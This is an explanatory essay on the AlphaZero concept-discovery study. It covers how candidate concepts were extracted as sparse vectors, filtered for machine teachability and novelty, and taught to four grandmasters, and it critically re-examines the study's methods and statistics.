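# Human learnability as a test of new machine concepts

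## What a machine concept is, and three ways it can be new

Human learnability is a test for concepts that researchers find inside neural networks. They show people examples of a concept, then check whether those people do better on examples they have not seen. The best-known use of the test concerns AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted candidate concepts from the program and discarded those that another network could not learn, along with those that human games already seemed to contain. They then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess. Success at that last step might confirm that a concept is new, or it might show that the concept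 was never very foreign to people. Which is true depends on what "concept" and "new" mean, and to some degree on how AlphaZero works.

### How AlphaZero plays

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, so it had no human games to learn from and none of the hand-written rules of thumb that earlier chess programs relied on. It began with random moves and after four hours was outperforming Stockfish, a world-champion program of the time, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games it learned from.

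The program consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes a chess position and computes a probability for every possible move (together these form **p**) and a number *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, that estimates the result. The search simulates many short continuations from the current position, which form a search tree. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The more often the search visits a move, the higher that move's probability in a revised set, **π**, from which the program picks what to play.

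Self-play improves the network by making it imitate the search. Once a game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result, −**π**ᵀ log **p** penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small. The network learns to produce in one pass something close to what the search found by simulating many continuations, so the next search starts from better guesses.

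This arrangement matters to whether AlphaZero has any knowledge to teach, because a machine could in principle win by calculation alone. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a traditional engine tens of millions. AlphaZero therefore calculates far more than people do, and some of its strength must come from that. But it beat Stockfish while looking at roughly a thousandth as many positions. Something in the network makes up the difference, and that is the natural place to look for concepts.

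Training also produces saved copies of the network, each made after a given number of training steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). Each copy can play chess, and the early ones play worse. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, played some of these copies against each other. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, but lost 79 and drew 20 of its 100 games against the copy from step 64,000.

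Chess players express such differences in strength as Elo ratings. What counts is the gap D between two ratings, which predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. The international chess federation publishes conversion tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a formula that comes close to them:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

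A rating gap of 75 points gives P ≈ 0.61. Over 100 games the stronger side should score about 61 points, for example with 22 wins, 78 draws and no losses. This is a fairly large gap. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish in their 100-game match of 2017, with 28 wins and 72 draws, the score corresponded to a gap of about 100 points by the same formula. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart, preferred different moves. They hoped that whatever the stronger version had learned since the weaker one was complex enough to be worth extracting.

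### A concept as a direction

When the network processes a position, each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called the layer's activations. Layer 19 of AlphaZero, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations for each position, so a position can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. To measure how strongly a position exhibits the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the concept vector and add up the products.

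In a layer with three activations, let the concept vector be (1, 0, −1). A position with activations (2, 0, 1) scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and a position with activations (3, 5, 0) scores 3, so the second position has more of the concept. Its middle activation of 5 doesn't affect the score because the middle entry of the concept vector is zero.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it contains nothing superfluous. This definition doesn't require a concept to be a direction. That is an extra assumption, which they call a strong one. They justify it by pointing out that researchers have recovered a wide range of concepts from many kinds of network by looking for directions. They concede that they may overlook concepts that the network encodes in some other way. Suppose a network marked some feature of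 a position by giving two activations the same sign, both positive or both negative. No single direction would separate the positions with the feature from those without it.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a method claiming to find a network's concepts without preconceptions still depends on a theory of what concepts look like. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a popular extraction tool that assumes features are linear and rarely active. Following earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, they also give three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. Misrepresentation must also be possible, so that someone who copies the pattern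 into the wrong place can make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. A direction can meet the first condition but fail the other two.

### Human concepts in a machine without human games

In 2022, before anyone tried to extract unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, checked whether it had familiar ones. They wrote human chess concepts as functions that a computer could evaluate on any position. Some were simple, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, and others came from Stockfish's evaluation code, such as its scores for mobility and king safety. For each concept, they took up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a linear probe, which is a direction in one layer's activations whose score matches the concept's value as closely as possible. They repeated this for every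 layer and for many saved versions of the network, and tested the probes on 30,000 positions not used in the fitting.

Many of the concepts were readable in this way. For many of these, the probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training had made the information accessible. Accuracy often stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted *v* from the difference in the number of each type of piece, and the weights settled near the values that beginners learn for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and its training did not reward playing like a human.

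The finding is only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it establishes information but not use. A more important limit for the present question is that a probe needs a concept someone has already written down, so the method could show how much of human chess was in AlphaZero but not what else was there. There were signs of something else. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into parts without using human labels, most of the parts from later layers remained unexplained. The link between Stockfish's measure of threats and AlphaZero's activations also strengthened for much of training, then weakened as the program grew stronger.

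### M, H and what lies between them

Schut and colleagues use H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. McGrath and colleagues were probing for concepts in the overlap, M∩H, while Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in M−H, which only the machine knows. They explicitly exclude strength that comes purely from computing power. They include new ways of reasoning about things people already know, so a concept in M−H may be an unfamiliar combination of familiar chess ideas.

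H is ambiguous, though. "What humans know" could mean what the chess world has collectively worked out, for which several centuries of games provide some evidence. It could also mean what one person knows. If "human" refers to the species, what people are able to know might matter more than what they know today. Each reading gives a different sense in which a machine concept can be new.

On the collective reading, a concept is new if it is **absent from the record of human play**. Schut and colleagues measured this kind of novelty before they involved any grandmaster. They preferred a measurement to expert opinion because judging novelty by eye is partly subjective. Almost any complex chess idea is related to a known one, such as a sacrifice of material, and describing it in words makes it sound familiar. Their novelty score compares how well one can rebuild a concept vector from AlphaZero's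 games and from human games. The record differs from collective knowledge, though, because a player may hold back an idea for years, and a pattern may appear in the games of people who never understood why it worked.

On the individual reading, a concept is new if **a particular expert doesn't know it**. The evidence is that the expert failed to find the right moves, which reveals little about what other people know and perhaps little about which concepts the expert knows. Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players develop biases about which concepts matter in which positions. If so, a grandmaster might know a concept well but never think of using it in a given position.

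In the sense that concerns ability, a concept is new if **no human could learn it**, whatever the teaching method and however much time they had. One pupil who learned the machine's concept, and not an easier substitute, would show that the concept is not new in this sense, but even many failed pupils would not prove that it is.

An idea can be new in one of these senses but not in another. It can be absent from the record but well known to a player who is saving it for a tournament, or unknown to one grandmaster but routine for another. A concept beyond human learning would be unknown to every expert, but a concept that is only missing from the record or unknown to a particular expert may still be easy to learn.

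A famous move in Go shows the first two kinds of newness together. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues use it as their prominent example of M−H. In DeepMind's 2018 account, Silver and colleagues say the move overturned hundreds of years of thinking. This is a developer's description of its own program, but it conveys how far the move departed from established play. On the day, it was reasonable to call the idea behind the move absent from the record, and Lee's surprise suggests that it was unknown to him too. The move entered the record as soon as he saw it. Players at all levels, including Lee, then studied it, and the idea is now available to anyone willing to work on it. If people have understood the idea, it was never beyond them, and it has since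 moved from M−H into M∩H, so whether an idea belongs to M−H can change over time.

(A move is also not yet a concept. The concept would be whatever makes moves like it good in other positions, and one can admire move 37 without having that.)

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for the concepts that would stay in M−H permanently. They write C_M for the concepts that the machine understands and C_H for those that the human interpreter understands. The alien concepts, C_A, are a subset of the concepts in C_M but not in C_H. By their definition, an alien concept is causally relevant to the machine's computation and fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

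The causal condition rules out directions that are present in the activations but make no difference to the moves, however strange they look. The incomprehensibility condition rules out concepts that are only difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that people may come to understand some unintuitive machine concepts through effort, translation or good explanations, and they do not count these as alien. They do not claim that alien concepts exist. They hope that networks have few or none that matter, since otherwise the attempt to explain networks to people may be "fundamentally flawed".

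Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wrote in the 2023 preprint of the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that extends past what humans have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". On this view, the knowledge may be new in one sense but is not new in another. The candidate concepts shown to the grandmasters had also already been filtered by whether a network could learn them. Suppose that a grandmaster fails to find AlphaZero's moves, studies its continuations, and then does better on fresh positions that exemplify the same concept. In which of the three senses does this show that the concept is new?

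## How the AlphaZero study extracted and filtered concepts

Schut and colleagues filtered candidate concepts in two steps before showing any to grandmasters. They first tested machine teachability, meaning whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn a concept from examples, and then filtered the concepts by novelty score. They tested human learnability separately, using only concepts that had passed both filters.

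### Knowledge that one agent can pass to another

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that "a unit of knowledge" can be made testable in many ways, and they choose transfer. They count something as a concept if one agent can pass it to another and it then helps the second agent solve a task. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks of birds. If nothing is passed on, or what is passed on doesn't help, there is no evidence of a concept. Because this definition requires teaching, a direction that mattered a great deal to AlphaZero's play would not qualify if no other agent could learn it.

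The study also restricts its search to concepts that explain plans. The 2023 preprint, with the running title *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, illustrates this with driving. "The car is on the highway" is a static concept because one moment is enough to establish it, whereas "the car is accelerating" is a dynamic concept because it takes a sequence of moments. The study looks for dynamic concepts in AlphaZero and uses static ones only to check the method.

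In one chess position from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened Black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time, but the researchers report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The queen move alone would not reveal the concept, which they describe roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They warn that any such label oversimplifies.

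### Positions on which two strong versions disagree

The raw material was the set of positions on which the two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. To find these, Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and compared the two networks' move probabilities, without any search. (In the preprint they put the stronger version's expected score at 0.68. The FIDE formula gives 0.61 for 75 points, and a score of 0.68 would take a gap of about 130.)

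Selecting these positions removes whatever both versions handle equally well, which must include most of ordinary chess, before any concept is extracted. But two strong networks can also disagree for uninteresting reasons. Two moves may be almost equally good, so that a slight change in the parameters reverses their order, or the weaker version may miss something that any grandmaster would see. Schut and colleagues claim only that concepts from this stage of training are complex. They say explicitly that the selection does not make the concepts new to people, which is why they need a separate measure of novelty.

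### Finding the sparsest vector

From each selected position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line, a sequence of positions that ends in the one AlphaZero rates most highly. The search tree also contains rejected lines, which have a lower estimated value or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues pair the chosen line with a rejected one and assume that a concept explains the preference. The chosen line might increase something good, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoid something bad, such as losing a piece. Sometimes the two lines are about equally good and the preference is arbitrary, so the researchers discard pairs with similar values and visit counts.

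They then look for a concept vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t ≤ T.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at one layer for the positions t steps along the chosen and the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected line at every step. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it drives most entries to exactly zero, which is how the method meets the requirement that a unit of knowledge contain nothing unnecessary.

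Suppose a layer has three activations and each line is one step long. The chosen line has activations (3, 1, 0) and the rejected line (1, 1, 1), so they differ by (2, 0, −1). If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher, then 2v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest ‖v‖₁ is v = (0.5, 0, 0), where ‖v‖₁ = 0.5. Relying on the third entry instead would take (0, 0, −1), which has twice the norm. The second entry is zero because the lines do not differ there. Minimising the Euclidean length instead would give (0.4, 0, −0.2), which uses every activation on which the lines differ. In a layer with 16,384 activations, such a solution would have very few zeros.

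If a second step has chosen activations (1, 2, 0) and rejected activations (2, 0, 0), the vector (0.5, 0, 0) no longer works, because it gives the chosen line 0.5 and the rejected line 1. The smallest vector that scores the chosen line 1 higher at both steps is (0.5, 0.75, 0). Each extra condition rules out some vectors that fit the others only by accident. For the same reason, Schut and colleagues use several rejected lines per position, which branch off from the chosen line at successive steps, up to five steps before its end. They hope this reduces noise and makes it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

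This example adds a margin of 1 to the problem that Schut and colleagues print. Without a margin, the problem has a useless solution, the zero vector. It gives every position a score of 0, so it satisfies every inequality as 0 ≥ 0, and it has the smallest possible ‖v‖₁. In the main text of both the journal version and the preprint, they state no margin or other condition that would rule this out.

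The researchers must have ruled out the zero vector somehow, because it would score 100% every time on one of their own checks, and their vectors scored lower. For this check, the preprint extracts vectors for concepts that people have already labelled, fitting them on 80% of the examples and counting how often the inequalities hold on the other 20%. At layer 19, the vectors scored 99% for concepts about pieces, 92% for a test suite of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation code. The researchers most likely used a margin, as in the example. Its size would not matter, since doubling the margin doubles the vector without changing its direction.

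The same figures are a rough measure of how well the extraction works. A random direction would satisfy about half of such inequalities, so 76% is clearly better than chance but leaves about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The test also covers only concepts that have labels, and no labels exist for the concepts the study was looking for.

The vectors from this step are best treated as candidates, because the optimisation has few conditions compared with the number of unknowns. If a chosen line has ten steps, and one rejected line branches off at each of the first five, there are at most fifty inequalities for 16,384 entries. Some vector will almost always satisfy them, whether or not a concept lies behind the choice of line, so the optimisation alone cannot show which vectors are meaningful. In the abstract of the journal version, Schut and colleagues compare the search for meaningful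 new knowledge in this space to looking for a needle in a haystack.

The optimisation also cannot distinguish pursuing something good from avoiding something bad. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. But if v solves the original problem, −v solves the reversed one with the same objective value. "More active pieces" and "fewer passive pieces" are the same direction with opposite signs, and the interpreter has to choose which description fits.

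The vectors might also all be tracking something banal, such as how well the player stands. Chosen lines lead to positions that AlphaZero rates highly, and rejected lines mostly lead to worse ones, so a direction that measured only the player's standing might satisfy the inequalities for nearly every position. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) offers some indirect evidence on this. Poupart trained sparse autoencoders on activations from chosen and rejected lines in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, and then tested whether a linear probe could tell from the resulting features which kind of line a position came from.

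The probe separated chosen from rejected lines only weakly. Its F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it labels a line as chosen with how many of the chosen lines it catches, was between 0.54 and 0.58 depending on the features it used. A coin flip would get about 0.5. So Leela seems to have no strong general signal for the better line, at least in the features that Poupart recovered. That makes it less likely that the AlphaZero vectors are all one banal direction. It also suggests, a little discouragingly, that the contrast between chosen and rejected lines provides little information. The evidence is not strong either way. Poupart reports problems with the autoencoders, including features that almost never fire and others that fire too often, and warns that the way the rejected lines are sampled may bias the results. The sampling warning applies to the AlphaZero study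 too.

### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

Testing whether a candidate concept can be taught requires examples of it. Schut and colleagues run AlphaZero's search on many positions and call a position a prototype of v if its chosen line scores at least as high on v as a rejected line at every step. They used the same inequality to find v, but here they apply it to new positions. They argue that one plan unites the prototypes, because the same vector fits them all. But a position can also fit by coincidence. Successive positions in a line resemble each other, so a direction that happens to favour the chosen line at one step will often favour it at the next. Teaching is therefore needed to test whether the prototypes have anything in common.

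The pupil had to understand chess but not the concept. A network could not learn chess from scratch on a small set of prototypes, so Schut and colleagues used saved copies of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. They measured how much a copy already knew by its overlap with the final version:

overlap = (number of test prototypes on which both prefer the same move) / (number of test prototypes).

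The student network for a concept is the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2. With 30 test prototypes, this would be the latest copy that agrees with AlphaZero on five or fewer.

Teaching consisted of imitation. Schut and colleagues split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then adjusted the student so that its move probabilities on the training set came closer to those of the final AlphaZero, the teacher. For each position they reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence

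KL = Σₘ p_T(m) log [p_T(m) / p_S(m)],

where p_T(m) and p_S(m) are the probabilities that the teacher's and the student's networks give to move m. It is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives three moves the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it is about 0.63. Nobody hands the student the concept vector, or any statement of what the prototypes have in common. The student receives only positions and the teacher's preferences, and the measure of learning is its overlap with the teacher on the test prototypes.

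A weak player that imitates a strong one will improve at most things, so better overlap does not show that the student acquired a particular concept. To test for this, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested all the students on both concept prototypes and random positions. In the cases they plot, the student is a weak early copy of AlphaZero from training step 16,000. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved on its held-out prototypes much faster than those trained on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play.

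Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, which is unexpected if prototypes teach only their own concept. The preprint reports that their gains on random positions were smaller than their gains on prototypes, so some of the learning does seem specific to the concept. The rest might come from the concept being useful in many kinds of positions, or from prototypes making good lessons in general, perhaps because the teacher's preferences in them are unusually clear.

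A stricter control would be to choose prototypes with a random vector and test whether students learn just as well from them. Schut and colleagues state that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the four conditions they plot in the main text do not include this comparison.

The baseline has a smaller problem. Schut and colleagues' formula uses overlap on the same test prototypes both to choose the student and to measure what it has learned. A student chosen for doing badly on certain positions was partly unlucky on them, so almost any further training would bring back some of those moves. Students trained on random positions share this advantage, so the comparison between the groups is still valid, but a single student's raw improvement is weaker evidence of learning.

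Machine teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, but it is hard to establish why they failed. Schut and colleagues give the figure when describing how they chose the student. They took the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". Read literally, this means the candidates were removed because no suitable student existed for them. That would happen if every copy able to play sensible chess already agreed with AlphaZero on a fifth or more of the prototypes, in which case AlphaZero had learned most of the rejected concepts early. This reading only works if they left out the very earliest copies, because a typical position offers around thirty legal moves and an untrained copy would nearly always fall below 0.2.

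The paper is also consistent with other explanations for why the filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. It introduces the filter as a check on whether the student improves, so some candidates may have failed because the student did not improve. It also mentions that many raw vectors apply to only one position, which would leave almost no prototypes to teach with. The main text doesn't divide the 97.6% between these causes or give the amount of improvement that counted as a pass. This gap matters for the whole study because only a concept that a student tried and failed to learn could have been too strange for it, and such concepts might be almost none or most of what the filter removed.

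### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones

The remaining candidates were useful to a network, but they could still be ideas that every club player knows. To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from games by human grandmasters through AlphaZero's network. This gives two matrices of activations for each layer, one for each set of positions, with one row per position and one column per activation.

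Schut and colleagues first compared the ranks of these matrices, treating rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts in a set of games. The rank is the number of independent directions among the rows. For example, if three positions have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), their matrix has rank 2 because the third row is the sum of the first two.

| Layer | Largest possible rank | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
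|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,616 | 730 | 728 |
| 19 | 16,384 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 256 | 86 | 88 |
| 23 | 16,384 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, and layer 23, in the part that produces move probabilities, because AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games at both. If AlphaZero's games span 8,269 directions at layer 19 and human games span 7,857, then at least 412 of AlphaZero's directions must lie outside the human set. But the ranks do not show that any of these directions is a concept or affects a move, and human games may also have directions that AlphaZero's games lack.

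The difference could simply mean that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the raw boards from AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than those from human games. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the input records which piece stands on which square. Once every kind of piece has appeared on every square somewhere in the sample, unusual combinations of pieces add little to the input's rank, even though the later layers respond to those combinations.

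The novelty score applies the same idea to one concept at a time. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues find the directions along which the activations vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They then ask how well the first k of these directions can rebuild the concept vector v. Writing bᵢᴴ for the directions from human games and bᵢᴬ for those from AlphaZero's games, the score is

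min over β of ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢ bᵢᴴ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢ bᵢᴬ‖²,

with both sums running from 1 to k. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible reconstruction from human games, and the second is the error that remains with AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games do better. The directions are perpendicular and of length 1, so the score also equals

Σᵢ (v · bᵢᴬ)² − Σᵢ (v · bᵢᴴ)²,

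which is how much more of v lies within AlphaZero's first k directions than within the human ones.

For example, let v = (1, 0, 1) and k = 2. Suppose the human directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and AlphaZero's are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The best reconstruction of v from the human directions is (1, 0, 0), with an error of 1. AlphaZero's directions reconstruct v exactly, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

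The formula that Schut and colleagues give for the score seems to use the wrong directions. They decompose a matrix Z as UΣVᵀ and build the score from the columns of U. Since the rows of Z are positions, each column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position, while a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The columns of V have the right length and span the rows of Z. The slip appears in both the preprint and the journal version. It is probably only notational, because the calculation would not run as printed, and U would be correct if the matrix were transposed.

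Setting k to the full rank would favour AlphaZero's games, which have the higher rank, so Schut and colleagues compute the score for various values of k and accept a concept only if the score is positive for every one. Any positive score is enough, so a concept passes even if it can be reconstructed only very slightly better from AlphaZero's games than from human games at each k.

Of the concepts that had passed machine teachability, 72.9% also passed the novelty filter, a high rate for a filter meant to catch what people already know. The rate may be high because late-learned concepts are mostly missing from human games, or because the novelty score is biased towards AlphaZero, since the vectors come from AlphaZero's own games and the lines it searched in them. Extracting familiar concepts from the same positions and counting how many pass as novel could test for this bias, but Schut and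 colleagues report no such calibration in the main text.

Both sets of activations that the score compares come from AlphaZero, so the comparison is also narrower than one between human and machine knowledge. The human matrix contains AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games, which can include ideas that the players missed. If grandmasters regularly reach a certain kind of position but always overlook the best plan, AlphaZero's activations on those positions may well represent that plan. The activations from human games would then easily reconstruct the plan's vector, and the filter would discard the concept as already known.

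The opposite error is also possible. A trap that every grandmaster knows may hardly ever occur in grandmaster games because everybody avoids it, so its vector could look new. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of newness in the first of the three senses, absence from the record of play. It is weak evidence of what any particular expert knows, and no evidence of what people could learn.

Of every 1,000 candidate concepts, 24 passed the machine teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty filter. Schut and colleagues report these results as percentages, so the number of survivors is uncertain. Their plot of novelty scores shows 120 accepted and rejected concepts from layer 19. If those were all the teachable concepts at that layer, and the percentages hold there, the layer had about 5,000 candidates, of which about 87 passed both filters. The grandmasters had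 limited time and worked on 13 concepts.

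## What the four grandmasters learned

Before the human study, a weaker version of AlphaZero had learned each of the 13 concepts from examples, which showed that they could be taught, at least to a machine. To test whether people could learn them too, Schut and colleagues recruited four players from the top 0.004% of the international rankings. They suspected that only experts at the frontier of human chess could learn something beyond it. A club player might miss the same moves because they lacked ordinary chess knowledge, so it would be unclear whether the concept was the problem.

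The preprint's acknowledgements name the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik held the world title from 2000 to 2007 and had helped McGrath and colleagues look for human concepts in AlphaZero. Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave is a former world champion at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, after taking part in the study. In the journal version, the researchers withhold the names to preserve anonymity. They identify players' scores only by number, so readers cannot match a score to a player.

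### Three phases at home

Each puzzle was a prototype with AlphaZero's continuation hidden. In Phase 1, each player spent two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, giving a move and the thinking behind it. In Phase 2, the player had one hour to study the same positions with AlphaZero's answers, each a main line and a few relevant side variations. In Phase 3, the player spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. The players worked at home, according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues.

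Every concept supplied four puzzles to Phase 1 and four to Phase 3, and chance decided which puzzles went to which phase. Three of the players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, and no concept went to two players. The researchers preferred to try many concepts once, because they could not tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn. (They give a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which counts the Phase 1 positions again in Phase 2. A player met 24 to 32 different positions.)

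The grandmasters received little teaching. With 12 puzzles, an hour allows five minutes for each of AlphaZero's answers. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words, because a written explanation could introduce its own errors, and they didn't label which positions shared a concept. Chess coaches also teach by setting puzzles on one theme, such as piece sacrifices, but their pupils usually know the theme. The grandmasters had four examples of each concept and had to work out from the positions and lines alone that the examples belonged together.

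Schut and colleagues used four filters to choose which prototypes became puzzles. These were separate from the two machine filters, which removed whole concepts. The grandmasters therefore saw selected examples of selected concepts, and they might have learned less from a concept's average prototype.

To be marked correct, a player had to find AlphaZero's move, and a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This removes much of the credit for lucky guesses, which matters because a grandmaster often has only two or three serious moves to choose between. But somebody had to judge the reasoning, and in the main text of the journal version, Schut and colleagues do not say who did this or whether that person knew which phase an answer came from.

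### The scores, and how much luck could explain

All four players did better in Phase 3 than in Phase 1. The counts in the table come from the journal version, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | How often luck alone would give a gain at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 21% |
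| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 44% |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 2% |

The fourth player's Phase 3 result differs slightly between the two versions of the study. It is 44% (7 of 16) in the preprint and 7 of 15 in the journal version, whose main text doesn't explain the missing puzzle. The journal version also still prints the preprint's gain of 6 percentage points, though 7 of 15 would make it 9. In both versions, this player solved one more puzzle after the teaching than before it.

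The figures in the last column come from assuming that the teaching had no effect and that each player would have solved the same puzzles in whichever phase they appeared. Because the puzzles were assigned to phases at random, the correct answers would then be split between the phases at random. The first player solved five of 24 puzzles, and all five would fall in Phase 3 about 2% of the time. Across the four players, at least 24 of the 37 correct answers would fall in Phase 3 about once in 60 tries. This calculation already allows for the possibility that the Phase 3 puzzles happened to be easier, since that would also result from the random assignment.

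So luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the result depends heavily on the first player, who started at zero. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a gain at least that large would happen by luck about one time in nine.

Schut and colleagues also report that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, and conclude that people could learn most of the concepts. That conclusion is too strong, because with only four puzzles per phase, the score on a single concept varies a lot by chance. If players had a 36% chance (the study's average) of solving each puzzle in both phases, four or five of the 13 concepts would still show an improvement, and about as many would show a decline. Eight rises against two falls is some evidence that something other than chance raised the scores overall, but it does not show which concepts the players learned.

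The researchers report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. (The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off because of chance.) But 0.12 cannot be the standard error of the 13 changes. Those changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with 8 positive and 2 negative. The smallest standard error they could have is 0.32, which would require five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. The researchers may have printed the squared error by mistake, since the square of 0.35 is 0.12. With a standard error of at least 0.32, the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. That would still be unusual if only chance were at work, but it is much weaker evidence.

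Outsiders cannot settle this, because the researchers withhold the individual answers for privacy reasons. They have published all the puzzles, so others could repeat the experiment with new players.

Before any teaching, the grandmasters found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves and gave acceptable reasons for them. A student network counted as ignorant of a concept if its agreement with AlphaZero was below 20%, and three of the four grandmasters started above that level. The comparison is rough, because the network chose its moves without search, while the players had several minutes per position and could find a move by calculation without knowing the concept. Still, the players already had some knowledge of what the concepts were about.

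### A concept that one player learned

A grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on the concept that Schut and colleagues describe most fully. In chess notation, each square has a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8. The move 9.Bg5 is White's ninth, a bishop to g5, and three dots after the number mark a move by Black.

In one of the Phase 1 puzzles, Black has a knight in the middle of the board and has not yet moved the king to safety. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings a bishop into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can chase the bishop away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

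White takes two moves to reach e3 but loses no time, because Black has used a move to push the pawn. It is Black's turn, just as it would have been after 9.Be3, and the position is the same except that Black's pawn now stands on h6. The pawn cannot move back, and Black's king is about to settle behind it.

The purpose of the pawn on h6 becomes clear four moves later. Black's king moves to safety, the two sides exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line of attack on the queen. Most players would save the queen, but AlphaZero takes the knight, lets Black capture the queen, and recaptures a bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up 9 points for a knight and bishop worth 6, plus a pawn. White then continues to bring pieces into play. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better because the pawn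 on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would be losing without that pawn.

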